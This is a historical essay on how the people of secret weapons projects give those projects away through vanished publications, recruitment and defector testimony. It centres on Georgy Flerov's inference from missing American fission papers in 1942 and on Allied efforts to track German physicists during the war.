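# Personnel signals of secret weapons projects: vanished publications, recruitment and defectors

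## What can the people of a secret project give away?

A personnel signal is evidence about a secret project that comes from the publications, jobs, movements or testimony of the people who work on it. Intelligence services and independent analysts have looked for such signals since 1939, first around nuclear weapons and later around biological ones, and the idea has recently returned in debates about artificial intelligence. They are looking for covert programmes, which are projects whose existence or purpose the owner hides. For example, a government may run a well-known institute and do weapons work there under the guise of research on electricity or public health.

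Following people makes sense only if a project cannot do without particular ones. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, lists scientific and technical personnel among the hurdles for nuclear, biological and chemical programmes alike. How scarce these people are depends on the job. OTA repeats an estimate that a state would need some 10 to 20 experienced engineers and a workforce of several hundred to build a small reactor that makes plutonium for about one bomb a year, together with the plant that extracts it. OTA thought that many developing countries could manage this. Warhead designers are far rarer. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, puts the number of fully fledged American designers at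 only 50 even at the height of the Cold War, and reports that the national laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one.

### Tacit knowledge

The training takes that long because much of what a designer learns is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain from practice and colleagues and that written instructions do not convey. The term comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early atom-smashing machine, yet Dennis notes that other laboratories often could not build one without the help of a Lawrence student. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to bombs. They argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned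 from the old one, later builders could not simply copy the weapon and would have to reinvent it to some extent.

Iran, for example, had the materials and plenty of information about how to build centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at enormous speed to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. But many of its machines went out of balance and disintegrated. Gholam-Reza Aqazadeh, who headed the country's Atomic Energy Organization, said on Iranian television in 2006 that engineers eventually discovered the technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands. The traces of sweat and skin they left were enough to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, estimates that Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably weeks of work before learning this.

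MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge covers both knowledge that nobody has put into words and knowledge that perhaps nobody can. "Wear fabric gloves" is the first kind, since it is easy to write down. The difference matters to anyone watching a project's people, because a visitor could have passed on the rule about gloves in one conversation, whereas a designer's judgement leaves the project only if the designer does.

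The weapons laboratories supply firmer evidence, though other factors complicate all of it. In 1952 the United States opened a second laboratory, at Livermore, whose designers had access to everything that Los Alamos, the original bomb laboratory, had put on paper. Livermore's first two tests failed, and one left the test tower standing. Dennis notes that the newcomers wanted designs and materials quite unlike those of Los Alamos, so their ambition was partly to blame. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, spied for the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. The Soviet Union had trouble copying the first plutonium device despite having his documents, and so did Britain despite having Fuchs himself. Soviet scientists took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, although they also had to create an entire nuclear industry in that time.

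A more recent case is weaker evidence than it first appears that weapons knowledge is lost when staff leave. To refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, the United States needed fresh supplies of a material known as Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the stockpile, had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, and the agency spent $69 million dealing with the problem. But GAO mostly blamed management. The new plant opened about a year behind schedule, almost exactly the length of the warhead's delay, and only $22 million was spent on solving production problems. In answers posted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency denied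 having lost the knowledge but conceded that retirements had complicated the work.

Dennis concludes, probably correctly, that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. He adds that the stock of tacit knowledge changes. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only for the one technician in each laboratory who had the manual skill, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. Where that happens, a secret project needs fewer people with rare skills, and outsiders have fewer absences to notice. How far it has happened for biological weapons is disputed.

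### The four kinds of personnel signal

Personnel signals appear in a rough order, starting with recruitment. A project has to hire or reassign specialists, and outsiders may notice the pattern. *Nuclear Weapon Proliferation Indicators and Observables*, a Los Alamos guide (Paternoster 1992), lists among the signs of uranium enrichment a cluster of people trained in the technologies it requires, such as large power supplies and high-speed bearings, and approaches to foreign consultants with a background in enrichment. OTA adds the sudden recall of scientists from abroad, and cites press reports of an appeal to émigré nuclear engineers to come home, ostensibly for civilian work.

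Carrigan found that states which build nuclear weapons, or come close, almost never recruit foreigners for any significant part of the work. They use their own citizens and send many of them abroad for training in the early years. An analyst who looks only for foreign bomb designers would therefore miss most programmes. Counting students abroad would cast suspicion on nearly every country, since most of the relevant graduate subjects, as OTA points out, have widespread uses.

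Once recruited, the specialists disappear from public life. They stop contributing to the open literature, the papers, theses and conference records that anyone may read, and their names drop out of conference programmes. In a famous example, American physicists stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission in the early 1940s. OTA reasons that a country with a legitimate, inspected nuclear industry should go on publishing about reactors and nuclear materials, so a sudden decline might be suspicious. The decline might also result from a budget cut, a wave of retirements or a move to private industry.

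Even when nobody publishes, people on a secret project leave traces because they still receive mail, travel, order things and keep up with old colleagues. A metallurgist and an explosives expert may give the same post office box as their address, or a theorist may make monthly trips to a town that has no university. Former co-authors may turn up one after another at the same obscure institute. OTA lists subtler traces: requests for computer codes that model matter at very high pressure and temperature, more frequent attendance at conferences on shock waves or optical instruments, and bulk purchases of declassified documents from foreign weapons laboratories. Such documents were among the papers seized in Iraq, so in that case they provided confirmation but no warning.

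Los Alamos had been drawing up such lists for some time. *A Summary of Indicators of Nth Country Weapon Development Programs* (Dougherty, 1978) treated scientific personnel as an area to observe, along with materials, testing and delivery systems. Both Dougherty and Paternoster started from earlier work on hypothetical weapons programmes and asked what an observer would see. That is a sensible way to make a checklist, but it cannot show how often the same signs appear in countries without a weapons programme. Paternoster cautioned that single indicators may mislead and that analysts have to read them in the context of a whole programme.

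Testimony by insiders usually comes last, because a person has to learn something before he or she can pass it on.

### Who talks, and to whom

How an insider comes to talk affects what they can know and why one might doubt them. A defector leaves a state or programme and tells a rival what he or she knows. That knowledge stops at the date of departure, and defectors often depend on their new hosts for a home and an income, which gives them a motive to please. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing to an authority or the public, with or without leaving. Whistleblowers tend to speak about what they think is wrong and may have little to say about the technical state of the work.

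A recruited agent is someone an intelligence service has picked out and persuaded to report to it, usually while staying in the job. Recruiters first look for people who appear to have access to the information they want, so the earlier signals (who vanished, who moved where) can help them decide whom to approach. Unlike a defector, an agent who is still in the job can go back and find the answer to a follow-up question.

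Wikipedia's *Clandestine HUMINT asset recruiting* (HUMINT means intelligence from people) notes that many sources offered information unasked, as "walk-ins" or "write-ins". A walk-in may be a plant sent to learn who the intelligence officers in an embassy are and how they work. A letter-writer is less risky for the service, which can check the person before making contact. The same person can write a letter, then report for years as an agent, and finally defect.

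### Existence, purpose and progress

An analyst needs to find out whether a secret project exists, what it is for, and how far it has got. Its purpose is often the hardest to establish. OTA wrote of signatures that give some indication of a weapon programme's "existence or status", but added that only a few of them point at all clearly to nuclear weapons.

The people of a secret project can give away its existence while revealing little about its purpose or progress. Suppose that a mid-sized country has nine chemists who publish regularly on fluorine compounds, and seven of them stop within a year. Their universities still list them, and two have withdrawn from a congress where they had agreed to speak. An analyst who can rule out retirement, illness and lost grants may reasonably conclude that someone has gathered them for work they are not free to discuss. The purpose of that work would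 still be unclear. Uranium has to be turned into a gaseous fluorine compound before a centrifuge can enrich it, but the enriched uranium may go into power stations or bombs, and a company with a new refrigerant to patent would also tell its chemists to keep quiet. The analyst would also learn almost nothing about progress, because the chemists would publish equally little whether they had succeeded in the first month or been stuck for five years.

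If the same institute also hires an engineer who designs high-speed bearings, enrichment becomes a much more likely explanation, because a centrifuge needs both specialities. It is still just as uncertain whether the uranium is for fuel or for a weapon, and settling that would take an insider or a sample of the product.

Estimates of progress also depend on how good the people are, which outsiders find hard to judge. Dennis thinks this hampered Western understanding of Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Intelligence agencies apparently assumed that the Iraqis would start where other states had left off. Iraq had instead gone back to calutrons, the magnetic separators that the United States used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient.

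### Personnel and physical evidence

Physical signals come from buildings, power, heat, purchases and materials, and some of them are very strong. According to OTA, overhead infrared sensors should easily detect an undeclared reactor big enough to make one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, if it is above ground and away from heavy industry. Plants that dissolve spent fuel release krypton-85, a radioactive gas, and measurements at an American plant suggested that instruments might detect it 10 kilometres away or more. A uranium sample can also show what the material is for, more conclusively than any list of missing authors. Paternoster puts weapons-grade uranium at 90 per cent or more of the fissile isotope, while Dougherty gives 3 per cent for power-reactor fuel, which will not make a bomb.

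Physical evidence of a secret weapons project can be faint or ambiguous. A small centrifuge plant gives off little heat, and high-explosive tests may belong to an ordinary munitions programme. Physical evidence also requires a plant or a test to observe, but a project has to assemble at least some of its specialists before it can build anything. Personnel signals therefore tend to come earlier, and they matter most where the plant is small.

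Analysts combine defectors' testimony with physical evidence because the two go wrong for different reasons. A defector may lie or exaggerate, but this does not affect physical evidence such as krypton in the air. A heat plume is real but does not explain the activity beneath it, which an insider might be able to do. Corroboration means confirming a source's claim with evidence that does not depend on that source, so two defectors who heard the same rumour do not corroborate each other.

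International inspection has focused almost entirely on physical evidence. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, audits nuclear material. After the Cold War, the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, published an article questioning why there was virtually no multilateral counterpart for weapons expertise. In 2007 Carrigan proposed a modest one, under which member states would tell the IAEA who goes where to work or train and which scientific collaborations are under way.

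## Did missing physics papers reveal the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union?

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through some foreign journals and noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union resume its own research. In the popular version, which Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* repeats, Flerov deduced that the bomb project existed and Soviet intelligence later confirmed it.

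Flerov noticed the missing papers and was right about why they were missing. But Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report on how to build a uranium bomb about six months before he wrote to Stalin, contrary to the popular account. The report probably did more than his letter to bring about Stalin's decision.

### How American physicists stopped publishing

It took more than a year of argument to stop the publication of American papers on fission. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases energy and a few more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, they sustain a chain reaction, which could be used in a power station or, if fast enough, a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other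 countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found secrecy alien.

News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard was living there, as was Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee and the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. When Szilard raised the need for secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, whereas Szilard thought it prudent to assume the worst. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he believed was studying fission, and warned him that a cable about withholding results might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, so the French published their finding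 that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Edward Teller argued for delay, and Fermi, who considered publication a matter of scientific morality, agreed to abide by the majority. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

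The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined in. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep the important results from military experts. Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues did not believe that everyone would keep to the pact, since as far as they knew only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting it. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had probably also seen an American news release that wrongly presented their discovery as a confirmation of work in Washington. In early April Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now".

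Columbia gave in. A note in Szilard's correspondence with the journal, held by UC San Diego Library, moved his own paper on neutrons from the 1 April issue to the 15 April issue, so the first attempt at secrecy delayed it by two weeks. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits this paper with prompting official uranium research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

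After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany withheld their fission results. American physicists kept publishing, so Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper concluding that a reactor made of uranium and carbon had a strong chance of working, and he asked Tate not to print it yet. At first he told Tate that the government was unlikely to request a delay, but in May he wrote that Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, had requested one. Weart describes the committee as leaving censorship to the physicists. Both accounts can be true, since Szilard reminded Briggs that the two of them had agreed on this in April, and Briggs seems to have done little more than let Szilard use his name.

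That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The reactor they wanted needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many, and carbon turned out to absorb hardly any. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually also asked him to keep it secret.

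This may have been the most valuable result the Americans withheld. Later in 1940 German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, the rare heavy form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Soviet scientists did not seriously consider carbon at first. Weart suggests that publication might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. His caution is justified, because historians have several other explanations for Germany's failure to build a bomb.

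In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that the common form of uranium would turn into a new, fissionable element inside a reactor. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission, but other physicists did, and some as far away as Britain protested its publication.

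The protest helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to settle the matter. According to Henry Smyth's official American history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (available from Atomic Archive), Breit had proposed a censorship committee to the National Research Council in April. In June he began writing to journal editors on his own initiative. They sent him uranium papers they were unsure about, and he circulated these to a handful of colleagues, then told the editors whether to print them. He expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit. Within a few weeks he controlled the publication of American fission papers, without any legal order. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

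Neither Weart nor Smyth gives the number of papers that Breit's committee held back. Smyth explains that the committee soon had almost nothing to screen because most American physicists had gone into some kind of war work. Many of the papers that an outside reader would have found missing from the journals had therefore never been written. Completed papers could be delayed for years. Szilard, for example, was still arranging the release of his reactor paper in the spring of 1946. To prove the date of one corrected page, he offered Tate a copy that he had posted to himself in February 1940.

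American newspapers and magazines could report the censorship freely. While Berkeley's 4,900-ton cyclotron was still half built, *TIME* reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications. It added that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice because there was so little new research that was not secret. Anyone who read *TIME* could learn about the censorship without opening a physics journal. But the policy covered all the sciences, so the announcement did not by itself point to uranium.

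### Flerov's argument

Flerov had good reason to follow the American literature closely, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being hit. They were studying uranium with an ionisation chamber, which registers fissions, and found that it kept registering them after they removed the source of neutrons. According to a passage quoted on a bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of any American response to the discovery helped to convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

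This is weak evidence. According to the blog itself, American physicists had another reason not to reply, since the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany in August 1939. A lack of replies to one paper is also much harder to interpret than the silence of a whole field, because a discovery may get no reply if nobody has read the paper or can repeat the experiment.

After Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet fission research largely stopped. The army sent Flerov to the Leningrad Air Force Academy to train as a bomber engineer. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he got permission to travel to Kazan and give a seminar, where he argued for resuming the work. One physicist in the audience remembered his case as serious and well grounded, but the seminar did not lead to a decision. In 1942 Flerov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor,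 and enclosed calculations for a chain reaction with fast neutrons and a sketch of a bomb that would fire one piece of uranium into another.

When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British and American bomb projects, described the episode in his 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Peierls dated the letter to April 1942. By his account, Flerov already believed that the work was urgent but had failed to convince his colleagues or government officials. Flerov became more determined when he found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals and concluded that there must be a secret project. In the letter, he proposed a meeting on nuclear research and warned that if the West got the bomb first, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet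 work.

So the missing papers confirmed a belief that Flerov had already formed from physics. He seems to have reasoned that a bomb looked possible, that able people in America were working on the problem in 1940 and would not have dropped it, and that they must be continuing in secret because their papers had disappeared. The argument depends mostly on the second point, which Flerov could judge better than an intelligence officer could because he knew which experiments ought to come next.

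Physicists can stop publishing for reasons other than a secret bomb project, as the Soviet Union's own case shows. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, two Leningrad physicists, published several papers on chain reactions in 1939 and 1940. They then calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare isotope that fissions easily, but the German invasion prevented publication. An American physicist who looked for Soviet fission papers in the spring of 1942 would have found that a strong group had stopped publishing just as its results became interesting. If he had reasoned as Flerov did, he would have concluded that Stalin was building a bomb. In fact the physicists had left for other war work, and Stalin had not yet ordered even a feasibility study.

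Flerov was right about the United States. But nuclear physicists could also stop publishing because they had moved to other war work, as Kurchatov did when he worked on protecting ships from mines. A later section covers how an analyst might tell bomb work from other war work by counting papers.

### The report from London

The intelligence that reached Moscow was much more specific. In 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch, both refugees working in Birmingham, had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of highly enriched uranium rather than the tons most physicists had assumed. The British government set up the MAUD committee of physicists to check their work. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium, that it might take two or three years, and that a particular method could enrich the uranium. Smyth records that the Americans received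 the official text on 3 October 1941.

A copy reached Moscow in the same month. The source was John Cairncross, one of the British spies later known as the Cambridge Five, and the Soviet embassy in London passed the report on, according to David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Moscow did nothing with it because the German army was advancing on the city and a bomb that might be ready in three years was not urgent. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also suspected a trap, because the Cambridge spies were sending material that seemed too good to be true.

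Stalin then received further information by a different route, about German work on a bomb. Abram Ioffe, the senior physicist whose Leningrad institute had trained most of the people in this account, drafted a detailed directive ordering a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible. Stalin signed it on 28 September 1942.

| Date | Journals and physicists | Intelligence and government |
|---|---|---|
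| June 1940 | Breit begins to screen American fission papers | |
| February 1941 | Victor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, asks the Soviet defence commissar for a uranium laboratory | |
| June 1941 | Soviet fission research largely stops | Germany invades the Soviet Union |
| October 1941 | | The MAUD report reaches Moscow, and Beria suspects disinformation |
| April 1942 | Flerov writes to Stalin | |
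| By September 1942 | Several physicists advise the government without seeing the intelligence | Reports of German work reach Stalin |
| 28 September 1942 | | Stalin signs the directive that Ioffe drafted |
| Late 1942 | Kurchatov starts planning and recruiting | Officials show Kurchatov the British report |
| 1943 | The army releases Flerov for nuclear research | |
| 1944–45 | | Klaus Fuchs sends reports from Los Alamos |
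| 20 August 1945 | | Stalin makes the bomb the state's highest priority |

*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) relies on recent research papers, most of them published abroad, rather than on missing publications. Maslov proposed using uranium-235 as an explosive and to drive aircraft, ships and tanks, and he asked for a laboratory as soon as possible. Leading physicists in Moscow had already criticised the idea. The defence commissariat's inventions office had doubts about the related applications from Maslov's group, and it issued the certificates only after the American bomb had exploded in 1945.

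Zeldovich and Khariton also relied on the open literature. Holloway notes that they based their estimate of 10 kilograms on a paper about critical mass that Peierls had published before the censorship took hold, and that Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish it. Soviet physicists thus learned from published papers that a bomb might be possible, and Flerov inferred from the missing papers that a rival was probably trying to build one.

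### Did the letter influence Stalin?

The case for Flerov's influence rests mainly on timing, since he wrote to Stalin in April and Stalin signed the order in September. Flerov had also written to Sergei Kaftanov, who handled scientific matters for the State Defence Committee, the small body that ran the war effort. Kaftanov later confirmed receiving the letter. An archivist's note at the Wilson Center Digital Archive describes Stalin as prodded by both his own scientists and intelligence about the Anglo-American project.

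However, nobody has established that Stalin saw the letter addressed to him. Peierls doubted that the letter alone would have made a difference. He thought instead that the MAUD report and the news from Germany made Stalin think seriously about resuming research. In the 2018 interview, Holloway traced the directive to the information about German work. *Periodic Table of chemical elements and Soviet atomic project* (2019), an article in a Russian chemistry journal, also attributes the directive to reliable intelligence, including some about Germany.

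Flerov's inference from the missing articles may have lent Stalin's decision some support through Kaftanov, but on this evidence it did not cause the decision. Without Flerov, Stalin would still have had a detailed British report, news of a German project, and Ioffe to draft the order. He would very likely have signed something similar, perhaps a little later. Flerov seems unlikely to have succeeded without the intelligence, because he was a junior physicist whose main new evidence was that some articles were missing. Maslov had failed to win support in peacetime with an argument from published physics, and by 1942 the country was fighting for survival.

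Flerov's observation that American papers had disappeared could have been more useful, because Beria feared that the British documents were a plant. The disappearance was independent evidence, since it did not depend on Cairncross or on anyone in the London embassy. It was also harder to fake than a report, because an entire profession would have had to be persuaded to give up credit for its work. It would not have ruled out a hoax, since Breit had organised the silence in a few weeks by writing letters, but it would have made one less likely. Peierls, summarising Holloway's account, does not describe anyone in Moscow putting the two pieces of evidence together. The officials who held the British report did not show it to the scientists they consulted.

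That secrecy has also affected how people remember the story. Kurchatov saw the intelligence in late 1942 but could not tell his colleagues where it came from. Some believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and many admired his intuition, which owed a good deal to the intelligence documents. Soviet physicists who looked back on 1942 could remember Flerov's campaign but could not know about Cairncross, so their recollections are poor evidence of why Stalin acted, though they are good evidence of what Flerov thought.

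Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a bitter dispute in Russia, after the Soviet Union collapsed, over how much credit for the bomb belonged to scientists and how much to the intelligence services. He thought the larger question was whether Russian science had made a real contribution or the country could only catch up by borrowing and stealing. The story of a lone lieutenant who deduces the Manhattan Project in a library suits the scientists, while former intelligence officers have an interest in crediting espionage, so both accounts deserve caution.

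The directive of September 1942 started only a small project, whatever Flerov's share in the decision. Kurchatov struggled to find people and materials in the middle of the war. Holloway estimates that the project had about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945, and in May of that year Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only another 400 for Kurchatov's laboratory. The crash programme came after the bombing of Hiroshima, and by 1951 the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people, including miners and construction workers. If Flerov had never written, the Soviet Union might have started its laboratory work somewhat later, but Hiroshima would still have shown Stalin that the bomb worked.

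### Readers in Germany and Japan

German physicists read the same journals, but there is little sign that they drew Flerov's conclusion, and they did not need it to begin their own work. In April 1939, soon after Joliot's group published its estimate of neutrons per fission, German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the war office about uranium. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes Heisenberg, the country's leading theorist, recalling that the authorities assigned a number of nuclear physicists to the problem as early as September 1939. That was nine months before Breit began to screen American papers.

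The Germans could still have learned from the missing papers that the Americans were serious, but Heisenberg, at least, does not seem to have expected an American bomb. In August 1945 the British were holding him and other German scientists at Farm Hall, a house in England fitted with hidden microphones. When he heard the first radio report of Hiroshima, he was sceptical and suggested that some dilettante had misled the Americans. He accepted that it was an atomic bomb after a later bulletin.

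Heisenberg's reaction is not conclusive. He may have assumed that the Americans had a secret uranium project but doubted that it could produce a bomb, particularly as he was unclear about how much fissile material a bomb would need. Anyone who thinks a bomb requires tons of uranium-235 will interpret missing papers as a sign of reactor research. A similar lack of publications alarmed Flerov but not Heisenberg, perhaps because they had different estimates of what was feasible.

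Weart traces how withholding results hindered German, Soviet, French and British teams. He does not discuss Japanese readers, and whether any of them noticed the missing papers remains an open question here.

### How much the missing papers could show

The gap in publications was fairly good evidence that a secret project existed by 1942, but it had appeared long before there was much of a project. In February 1940 the US Army and Navy provided $6,000 for uranium research. When Breit began writing to editors that June, the government had not yet signed any uranium research contracts. The first, for $40,000, took effect in November. A year later there were 16 projects worth about $300,000 in total, while the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar, had an approved budget of several million dollars. The government did not decide to enlarge the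 uranium programme until December 1941.

Szilard, Breit and their colleagues censored themselves because they feared what Germany might do with their results, so the missing papers showed how dangerous they thought the subject was but very little about how much anyone was spending on it. A Soviet reader who inferred from the silence in late 1940 that the United States was working vigorously on a bomb would have been wrong. Flerov drew the same inference in April 1942, when the journals looked much the same, and was right because the American government had decided to expand the work about four months earlier.

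The missing papers were also weak evidence that the research was for a weapon. The results physicists withheld in 1940 included Szilard's reactor design, the absorption figure for carbon, and Turner's prediction about plutonium, and the first two would have been just as useful for building a power station. Joliot's team had thought industrial nuclear power was much closer than weapons. Flerov could identify a bomb as the likely aim because he had already calculated how one might work.

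Spies revealed more about progress toward a bomb than the journals could. When Kurchatov read the MAUD report, he judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. The reports that Klaus Fuchs sent from Los Alamos, where he arrived in 1944, came too late to explain the directive of 1942, but they do explain much of what followed. Fuchs told the Soviets that plutonium undergoes spontaneous fission at such a high rate that firing one piece into another would not work. The designers had to surround a plutonium core with explosives and compress it. Flerov had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium, but Soviet scientists had no plutonium in which to measure it. In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the bomb itself.

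Even that access had limits. Soviet agents reported in advance that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July 1945, but they gave the wrong date, 10 July, and an expected yield of five kilotons. Holloway has seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan. Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and Kurchatov decided to copy the American bomb because that was the quickest way to build one. But Khariton and his colleagues checked everything themselves because they could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable.

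## What did the West learn by following German and Soviet physicists?

British and American intelligence officers also watched physicists for signs of a bomb, and they had more information than Flerov did. During the war they checked whether Germany's physicists had left their usual work, and found little sign that they had. From 1945 they traced the German specialists whom the Soviet Union had taken east for its atomic project, and within ten years they had located all the main groups.

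The wartime evidence about German physicists was right, but the head of the Manhattan Project did not rely on it until Allied troops had captured the physicists. After the war, evidence showed early on that a Soviet project existed, yet the American government expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came.

### German physicists at their usual posts

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had seen no intelligence about Germany, but assumed that German physicists were as able as his own colleagues and had started earlier. Some firmer evidence came from Norway, where, HistoryNet notes, the Germans had quickly rebuilt a heavy-water plant after an Allied raid damaged it.

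An easy way to test Compton's assumption was to check whether German physicists were where they would normally be. Peierls had taken his doctorate in Leipzig and knew many of them. By the usual account, he went through German journals and universities' lecture lists for the coming term, and concluded that most physicists were still at their posts and teaching their usual subjects.

Normal lecture lists were evidence against a German crash programme because such a programme would have emptied the physics departments, much as war work had done in the United States. A German project on the American scale would have needed a similar number of physicists, from a community that had lost many members, including Peierls, to emigration.

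The lists could not rule out a small project, because a professor can teach and still do reactor calculations. The Germans were in fact doing modest reactor research. A university can also keep printing the name of someone who has left, so a list is more reliable if somebody has seen the professor in person.

One of Britain's sources was Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who spied while working for the scientific publisher Springer, a job that gave him good reason to talk to physicists. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. It could easily track Heisenberg's movements, which would have been odd if he had been directing a secret industrial project, and it saw no attempt to build plants large enough to make a bomb.

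### Why Groves would not rely on it

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, only partly accepted the British conclusion. In January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington, agreeing that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon but calling the British evidence "indirect and negative". Germany reportedly had enough raw material, and its scientists had taken an early interest in the problem. Groves thought the Allies could not safely disregard the danger until both points were explained.

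Groves had a reasonable case for not relying on lecture lists to rule out a German bomb. The lists cover physicists, whereas a plant for enriching uranium mostly needs engineers and chemists, whom Germany could have recruited from industry. The number of absences an analyst should expect also depends on how hard the bomb is to make. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, never ruled out that the Germans might find an unexpected way to enrich uranium, and such a method would have needed fewer people. Wrongly believing in a German bomb would also have done far less harm than wrongly dismissing one, since the first mistake would hurry a project the United States was already paying for and the second might let Germany destroy London.

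Groves also had a motive to keep the question open, because fear of a German bomb justified almost anything he requested for his project. Other officials were already discounting the danger. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few congressmen that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but in June he described the race in the past tense.

Late in 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a gun and had to judge from his own impression whether Germany was close to a bomb. He thought it was not. Germany's decision to let its leading theorist lecture in a neutral country was probably better evidence than anything Berg could have learned from the lecture, though neither alone would have satisfied Groves.

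### What Alsos found at Strasbourg

According to a book review in War on the Rocks, the first American scientific intelligence programme began in the summer of 1942 and faltered until the Manhattan Project absorbed it in September 1943. It grew into the Alsos mission, which sent teams of soldiers and scientists behind the invading armies to find German physicists, laboratories and papers. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist, led the scientific side.

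Alsos targeted Strasbourg partly because of who worked there. According to HistoryNet, clues in France and Holland indicated that the Germans had appointed several leading scientists to the city's university and ordered new equipment for nuclear research. French troops took Strasbourg in November 1944, and the Alsos commander, Boris Pash, rounded up several German physicists who were posing as medics. Big Think reports that they revealed nothing under interrogation, so Goudsmit's team read their papers. Goudsmit also drew on captured laboratories, interviews with other scientists and tests of river water for radioactivity. By the end of the month he had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time".

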